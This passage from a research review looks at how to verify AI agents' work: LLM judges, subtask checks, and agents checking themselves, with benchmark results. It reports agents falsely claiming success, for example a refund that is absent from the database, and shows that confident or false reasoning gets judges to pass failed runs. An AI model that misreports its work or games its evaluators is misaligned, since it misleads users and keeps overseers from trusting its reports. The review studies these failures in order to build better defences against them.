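A judge may give a bad run high scores because it accepts the agent's account of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", where an agent reports success despite failing, for example by claiming to have issued a refund that isn't in the database. This happened in 616 of 1,730 failed customer-service runs across eight model families. When five LLM judges were tested on telling false successes from real ones, the best AUROC was 0.64, from a judge that didn't see the agent's closing message.

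Advani attributes this to confident wording. Three of the judges rated runs that ended with a claim of completion as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gap is reasonable, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. When Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's messages and the tools' replies, the best AUROC was still only 0.605, so the judges also had trouble telling from the tools' replies whether the task was done.

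*Gaming the Judge* (2026) better isolates the effect of the agent's words. It rewrites the reasoning that web agents wrote between actions in 800 runs, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent chose 31 March as the check-in date instead of 30 March. The judge failed the original run but passed it when the rewritten reasoning included a false claim that the date was right.

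When the reasoning described progress that hadn't happened, the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V wrongly passed rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone without new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. Of the nine judges, those with stronger visual reasoning, such as o4-mini, were misled less. Two agents that differed only in their instructions for how to write their reasoning succeeded about equally often, but judges overestimated the more confident one's success rate by about 20 points.

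The two studies tried several defences. In the second column, a judge with no defence scored at most 0.576.

| Defence | Best AUROC, Advani | Extra false passes, *Gaming the Judge* |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the closing message | 0.640 | not tested |
| Remove the agent's text or reasoning | 0.605 | none possible, but the judge recognises fewer real successes |
| Give the judge a checklist or rubric | 0.576 | fewer for some judges |
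| Tell the judge to go turn by turn | 0.590 | not tested |
| Warn the judge not to trust the reasoning | not tested | GPT-4o: from 27 to 18 points |
| Use more votes or longer reasoning | not tested | fewer, but still substantial |

Two defences in *Gaming the Judge*, strong warnings and removing the reasoning altogether, lowered the share of real successes that judges recognised by 10 to 20 points. The paper concludes that these defences mostly make judges stricter, not better at telling real progress from claimed progress.

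A small classifier that Advani trained on word patterns did better than any judge, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. Its advantage shrank when it was moved between airline and retail tasks, where its AUROC was at most 0.70. Advani also reports that the classifier finds 72% of false successes when it flags a tenth of all runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. That comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes made up almost half of its test set, but only about 7% of the classifier's. Flagging a tenth of the judge's test set could find little more than 20% of the false successes in it.

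Adding more judges may not help if they all make the same mistake. In *trajectory-judge*, a majority of three votes missed an invented promise in 42 runs, and in 32 of those no vote went against the run. In one case, a judge that checked every step passed, with a confidence of 0.92, a reply about cancelling a nonexistent subscription. These votes all came from one model, but none of Advani's five judges did well either, even though they came from different developers.

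Most of these judges graded whole runs, so the evidence about step scores is indirect. The rubric and the turn-by-turn instruction come closest to subtask scoring, and neither gave reliable protection. A judge that scores a single step from the agent's description would have even less to check that description against. Comparing each claim with the stored data, as Sauron does, addresses the problem more directly.

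### Verifier error or real difference?

If a graph contains everything the task requires and every output is right for the task, the result must be right. So when all subtasks pass by the absolute standard but the result fails the final test, the verification contains an error. The graph may lack a step, a judge may have accepted a wrong output, or the final test may be at fault. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks where one check accepted an alternative solution and another rejected it for changing the database.

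This reasoning doesn't apply to verifiers that judge an agent by what it knew at the time. In Rosset and colleagues' login-wall example, the agent correctly gets full credit for process and a failing mark for outcome.

A correct final result does not guarantee that the steps were correct. When a run succeeds with a low score, a reviewer has to look at the lowest-scoring step. If the agent broke a rule there, or made an error that was cancelled only by luck, the low score points to a real problem. If the agent undid the error without lasting harm, or took a sound route that was missing from the graph, failing the run is a mistake.

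## Do agents succeed more often when subtasks are checked during the run?

Most of the verifiers described so far evaluate a run after it has ended. A verifier can also score each subtask as soon as the agent finishes it. The run continues if the subtask passes; otherwise, the system can retry it, repair the part of the graph that depends on it, or make a new plan. Yao and colleagues' SeqCV does this on a smaller scale, accepting a stretch of text only if several models support it.

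In the egg run with the single slip, a check after step 2 rejects 12, the agent tries again and gets 13, and steps 3 and 4 each run once. If the check came at the end, the agent would have to repeat steps 3 and 4 as well, even if the check traced the error to step 2, so the early check saves two steps. But a false alarm adds work. If step 2 returns 13 and the check rejects it, the agent repeats a correct subtraction and might get it wrong the second time.

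Suppose step 2 goes wrong in 10 runs out of 100, and the check has AgentEval's recall of 0.89 and false positive rate of 7%. It catches about 9 errors, which avoids 18 later steps, and raises about 6 false alarms, which lead to 6 retries. The net saving is about 12 steps for 100 checks, so checking reduces total work only if each check takes less than about an eighth of the work of a step. This assumes that a reliable final check would have caught the error anyway. Without one, the early check may be the only thing that stops a wrong answer from reaching the user.

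### A planner that writes the tests

Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a full version of this loop, called VERIMAP, and published it at the EACL conference in March 2026. It works as follows:

1. A planning model, GPT-4.1, draws a DAG of subtasks. Each node has an instruction, named inputs and outputs, and a set of tests.
2. A test is either a Python assertion or a criterion in words for an LLM judge. For step 2 of the egg plan, the planner might write `assert outputs["remaining"] == inputs["laid"] - inputs["eaten"]`.
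3. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, carries out one node at a time. It sees the instruction and inputs for that node but not the user's original task.
4. The node passes only if it passes every test. Otherwise, the model receives the error message or the judge's explanation and tries again, up to three attempts in all.
5. If the third attempt fails, the planner receives the old plan and a record of the failed node and its nearest ancestors. It writes a new plan, and the run starts again from the top. The system gives up after five rounds.

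VERIMAP's last step would throw away the correct results of steps 1 to 3 of the egg plan if step 4 failed three times. Zhai and colleagues' HyperAgent instead keeps what it has observed and revises only the rest of the plan.

Xu and colleagues compared VERIMAP with single agents and two simpler teams. MAP plans but doesn't verify, and MAP-V adds an LLM judge that checks each result against the subtask's instruction. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. MultiHopRAG contains questions about a collection of news articles, HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard are programming tests, and Olympiads contains competition mathematics.

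| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| MAP | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| MAP-V | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VERIMAP without replanning | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |
| VERIMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

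VERIMAP has the best score on every benchmark, but its lead over GPT-4.1 working alone varies a lot. The lead is 9.8 points on MultiHopRAG, 4 points on BigCodeBench-Hard (3 of 74 tasks), and 0.4 points on Olympiads (2 of 500 problems).

Checking helps partly by undoing the harm caused by splitting the task. On GSM8K, the source of the egg problem, GPT-4o-mini solved 90.0% of problems alone, but the unchecked team solved only 57.2%. The generic judge raised this to 87.0%, and VERIMAP reached 93.6%. VERIMAP also passes results between nodes as named variables, which MAP doesn't, so its tests may not account for the whole gain. No system got extra attempts without checks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of retrying.

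Replanning added between 2.7 and 9.5 points, with most of the gain on the two hardest benchmarks. It added nothing to MAP-V on BigCodeBench-Hard, where the generic judge rejected almost nothing.

In one of the Olympiad problems, a test in VERIMAP caught an error that MAP-V missed. The problem gives the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 and asks for a value of x that is never a solution, whatever a is. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, but only x = 2 is correct, because at x = −2 the equation holds for every a. MAP-V accepted both values. VERIMAP's plan had an extra arrow that brought the original equation from step 1 to step 3, and a Python test rejected x = −2. The model corrected its answer on the next attempt.

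### When the planner and its tests share a mistake

The planner writes both the subtasks and the tests, so one misreading of the question can affect both. In the egg plan that wrongly stops after step 3, the last test would check only the subtraction, so the answer of 9 eggs would pass. The model that carries out the steps can't detect the mistake because it isn't given the question.

Xu and colleagues counted how often the checks passed a wrong result or rejected a right one.

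| Benchmark | VERIMAP, wrong but passed | VERIMAP, right but rejected | MAP-V, wrong but passed | MAP-V, right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 21.2% | 4.8% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| HumanEval | 2.1% | 18.6% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 23.0% | 21.6% | 71.6% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 6.4% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 1.8% |
| Olympiads | 55.4% | 1.0% | 65.4% | 1.4% |

These seem to be shares of all tasks, since MAP-V's 71.6% on BigCodeBench-Hard is exactly the share of tasks it got wrong (though its HumanEval figure is a little too high to fit). If so, VERIMAP's tests passed nearly all of its wrong answers on Olympiads, where it got 58.8% of the problems wrong. Its tests were much better at catching wrong programs, but they also rejected many correct ones. A false alarm from a badly written test wastes a lot of work, because the test will reject a correct result three times in a row and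 then force a new plan.

The results also depend on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VERIMAP solved 64.6% of MultiHopRAG, compared with 74.2% for the unchecked team and 84.4% for Claude alone. With o3 as the planner, VERIMAP scored 9.8 points higher than o3 alone on Olympiads but 6.4 points lower on HumanEval. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model is good at a kind of problem, writing a good plan may be harder than solving the problem directly.

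VERIMAP added only about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each task, since a cheap model did most of the work. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and most of the tasks are short, so the tests could have a quite different effect on a newer agent that works for hours.

### How often should a verifier step in?

VERIMAP checks every node. Two other studies vary how often the verifier steps in, but they check points along a sequence of actions instead of nodes in a graph.

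Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, had a model watch an agent and send it written feedback. The model sent feedback either only when the agent tried to stop, or both then and after every five steps. They tested a plain verifier and an improved one. The improved verifier first sees only the request and the first screenshot, and describes how people normally do this kind of task. It then uses that description to judge the run, which makes it less likely to approve whatever the agent did. The table shows success rates in per cent.

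| Verifier | OSWorld (desktop tasks) | VisualWebArena (web tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 45.0 |
| Plain, at the end | 23.4 | 46.1 |
| Plain, every five steps | 24.3 | 46.9 |
| Improved, at the end | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Improved, every five steps | 26.5 | 54.9 |

Checking more often raised the success rate in every case, but only by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. On OSWorld, 1.6 points is about 6 of the 369 tasks. On web tasks, using a better verifier helped far more than checking more often.

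Andrade and colleagues expected early checks to matter more on the desktop, where an agent can delete a file or do something else that is hard to recover from. The results by application are mixed. With checks every five steps, success rose from 36% to 47% on email tasks in Thunderbird and from 9% to 13% on tasks that use several applications, but fell from 35% to 29% on presentations and from 62% to 57% on VS Code tasks. Each application has few tasks, so these differences may be mostly noise.

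False alarms rarely caused failures. On VisualWebArena, the improved verifier flagged successful runs in 7.4% of tasks, and only 0.8% of tasks went from success to failure as a result. Usually the agent did some extra checking and gave the same answer. In one harmful case, a user would have accepted an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the verifier required the cheapest across both. The agent couldn't get back to the Ohio listings and ran out of steps. The improved verifier also raised the number of tokens per task to 2.2 times the agent's own use.

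In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a verifier checks actions even earlier, before the agent takes them. The agent proposes several next actions, the verifier ranks them, and the agent carries out the top-ranked one. This prevents mistakes instead of detecting them, and the verifier never judges a finished subtask.

In a first experiment, MiniMax-M2.7 attempted the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Without a verifier, it solved 75.5% in an average of 46.4 steps. Ranking three candidates at every step raised the solve rate to 76.2% and shortened the average run to 38.2 steps, but cost 2.16 times as much. With five candidates, the agent solved 76.0% in 35.9 steps at 2.32 times the cost. Generating and ranking the extra candidates added more cost than the shorter runs saved.

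The choice of steps to check also seemed to matter. Checking only the last steps of a run, about 4% of all steps, gave a success rate of 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost, while checking every fifth step gave 75.0%. Each method was tested only once, and the difference is 8 tasks. Repeated runs in the main experiment varied by about a percentage point or more, so the order might change if the two methods were tested again.

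Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to decide when a comparison is worthwhile. It scores the agent's first proposal. If the score is high, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. Each row below is an average of three runs, and costs are relative to having no verifier.

| Strategy | MiniMax-M2.7, solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved | Cost |
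|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Choose among three finished runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Every step, ranked by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, ranked by the untrained small model | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

In these repeated runs, having the agent's own model check every step brought almost no benefit at more than three times the cost. Selective checking covered fewer than 4% of steps and gained 1.7 points, or 8 to 9 tasks, with each agent. This gain is small, not much larger than the variation between runs. The cost figures are based on the small model being free to run. Zou and colleagues chose the threshold for MiniMax using 202 tasks from the same benchmark, which may inflate that result. However, the gain was about the same for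 DeepSeek, for which they didn't tune the threshold.

MiniMax did worse when it was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and had to offer varied ones, solving only 69–70% of tasks. Zou and colleagues think that having to invent alternatives disrupted how it explored the code.

Checking every step sometimes helps. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash agents succeeded steadily more often on customer-service and terminal tasks as the number of candidate actions per step grew from one to nine. A weaker agent may propose more bad actions for a verifier to reject, but the two studies also use different verifiers and tasks.

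### Checks between the agents in a team

When several agents divide up a task, each agent's output is a natural subtask to score. In *MAS-ProVe*, Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this on six existing multi-agent systems, all running on GPT-5-mini. Checkpoints came either after each agent's output or after each full round by the team. At each checkpoint, the system produced three versions of the output and continued with the one a verifier preferred.

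They used competition math problems from 2024 and 2025 and GAIA research questions, which gives 18 combinations of system and benchmark. The table, calculated from their results, shows the number of combinations in which the average score rose.

| Verifier | After each agent | After each round |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-5-mini) | 15 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Reward model trained on whole answers | 11 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
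| Reward model trained on single steps | 8 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

The paper concludes that checking the process doesn't consistently improve results. That is fair for the verifiers as a group, but the LLM judge improved most combinations, by an average of about 5 points when it checked each agent. The reward models were trained on other kinds of text, mainly a single model's answers. The one trained on single steps learned from mathematics, and it still didn't help in most cases.

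These numbers are noisy. Each mathematics set has only 30 problems, and some scores varied by more than 10 points between runs. The systems without a verifier also produced only one version of each output, so they used much less computation.

The checks mostly made the teams more consistent. With them, a team solved every time the problems it had previously solved in one or two of three runs. It rarely became reliable on problems it had never solved, since a verifier can only choose among the versions it is given. Showing the judge only the current output worked about as well as showing it the full history, so subtasks can be scored with less compute.

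### Agents that check their own work

Many agents already test their work without being told to. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for ten agents on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. LLM judges found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point and ran the benchmark's own test to see whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it.

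On average across the ten agents:

- The agents checked 99.5% of their first solutions.
- They detected 61.4% of the wrong ones.
- When they reported an error, there really was one 92.7% of the time.
- When their checks found nothing wrong, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time.
- They managed to repair 49.4% of the errors they detected.

An agent's report that it has found a mistake is therefore strong evidence of one, but its report that everything works is right little more than half the time. This is partly because so many first solutions were wrong. Together, the detection and repair rates suggest that the agents found and fixed only about three in ten of their wrong first solutions. Even so, the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first version and the last.

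Training can improve this. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on those checks and repairs. For Qwen3.5-27B, success rose from 46.4% to 63.3%, compared with 55.1% after training on complete runs by the stronger model. The small model seems to learn more from corrections of the kinds of mistakes it makes.

These checks all apply to complete solutions. An outside verifier can also do this checking, and *Agent-as-a-Verifier* reports that its slow, evidence-based check raised an agent's success on three benchmarks when the agent could act on the findings. Neither result shows whether checking each subtask earlier would have raised success more.

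### Checks on a graph that grows

In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents check too late. They used GPT-5.5 to classify the content of 4,842 steps by purpose, drawing on 193 runs on terminal tasks. Verification took up at most 14% of an agent's output and came almost entirely near the end. Among the third of runs with the least verification, 36% succeeded, compared with 74% among the third with the most.

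This doesn't show that more checking causes success. The comparison pools several models and agent programs, and a better model may both check more and succeed more. A run that gets stuck may also never reach the stage where the agent would check anything. About a quarter of the runs with the most checking still failed.

The GAD system starts with a single node for the user's whole task. An agent begins work on it and adds subtasks only when it finds they are needed. Each new node has a goal and acceptance conditions, and an arrow between two tasks means that one depends on the other's verified result. If a result fails its conditions, the agent receives feedback and repairs the result. The original node has to pass its own check at the end.

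For the egg problem, an agent might add a node for the number of eggs left to sell. The multiplication could start only after that node passed its check, so if the check caught a slip to 8 eggs, the error would not reach the multiplication. The final check compares the answer with the original question about Janet, so it might catch the plan that stops at 9 eggs, which VERIMAP's tests would let through.

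Shen and colleagues report that GAD succeeded more often than the systems they compared it with, on terminal tasks and on 51 hard software repairs, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. It also used fewer tokens than the other multi-agent systems on tasks that both solved. GAD differs from those systems in how it divides work, shares information, and checks results, so its lead doesn't measure the effect of the subtask checks.
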